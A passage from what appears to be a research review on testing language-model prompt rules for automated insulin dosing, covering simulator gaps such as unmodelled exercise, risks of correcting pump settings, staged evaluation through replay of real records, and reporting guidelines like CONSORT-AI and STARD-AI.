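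The problem is worse for exercise. The original simulator does not model physical activity, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, yet the expert-rule prompt instructs the model to estimate exercise from the glucose trend. Luo and Zhu don't mention adding exercise to SimGlucose. If they didn't, the model is mistaken every time it lowers a dose because it suspects exercise. Li and colleagues' simulator includes exercise, illness and faulty pumps, so it is better for testing that instruction.

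No simulator in these studies models how people adjust to their equipment. Someone whose pump underestimates active insulin may have changed its settings to compensate. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* warns that correcting the pump's calculation can then cause overdoses, because the changed settings remain. A new prompt rule about accumulated insulin could cause a similar problem with settings that had worked well enough without it.

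*Diabetes Technology*, a review of glucose monitoring and control, recommends simulation for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs, but cautions that success in a simulator doesn't guarantee success in people. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, a review of patient-specific computer models, counted only four studies that ran clinical trials, compared with 21 that used accuracy measures or similar statistics.

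In the replay stage, a developer could test a rule without a simulator by taking glucose and insulin records from real pump users, with their consent, and comparing the doses a model proposes with and without the rule. This would show whether the dose changed, but not what would have happened to the patients. Sarkar proposes starting with replay on real records, then running the controller in the background without letting it dose, and only then moving to supervised studies and outpatient trials.

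Afrasyab found no reporting guideline for computer tests of clinical language models and borrowed principles from several others, including CONSORT-AI for randomised trials, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation and STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy. These principles include choosing the main analysis in advance, reporting each model separately, and stating the intended use and limits. A report on a dosing rule should also include the full text of every prompt, the exact model version and temperature, and the individual doses, so that others can check whether the rule changed them.
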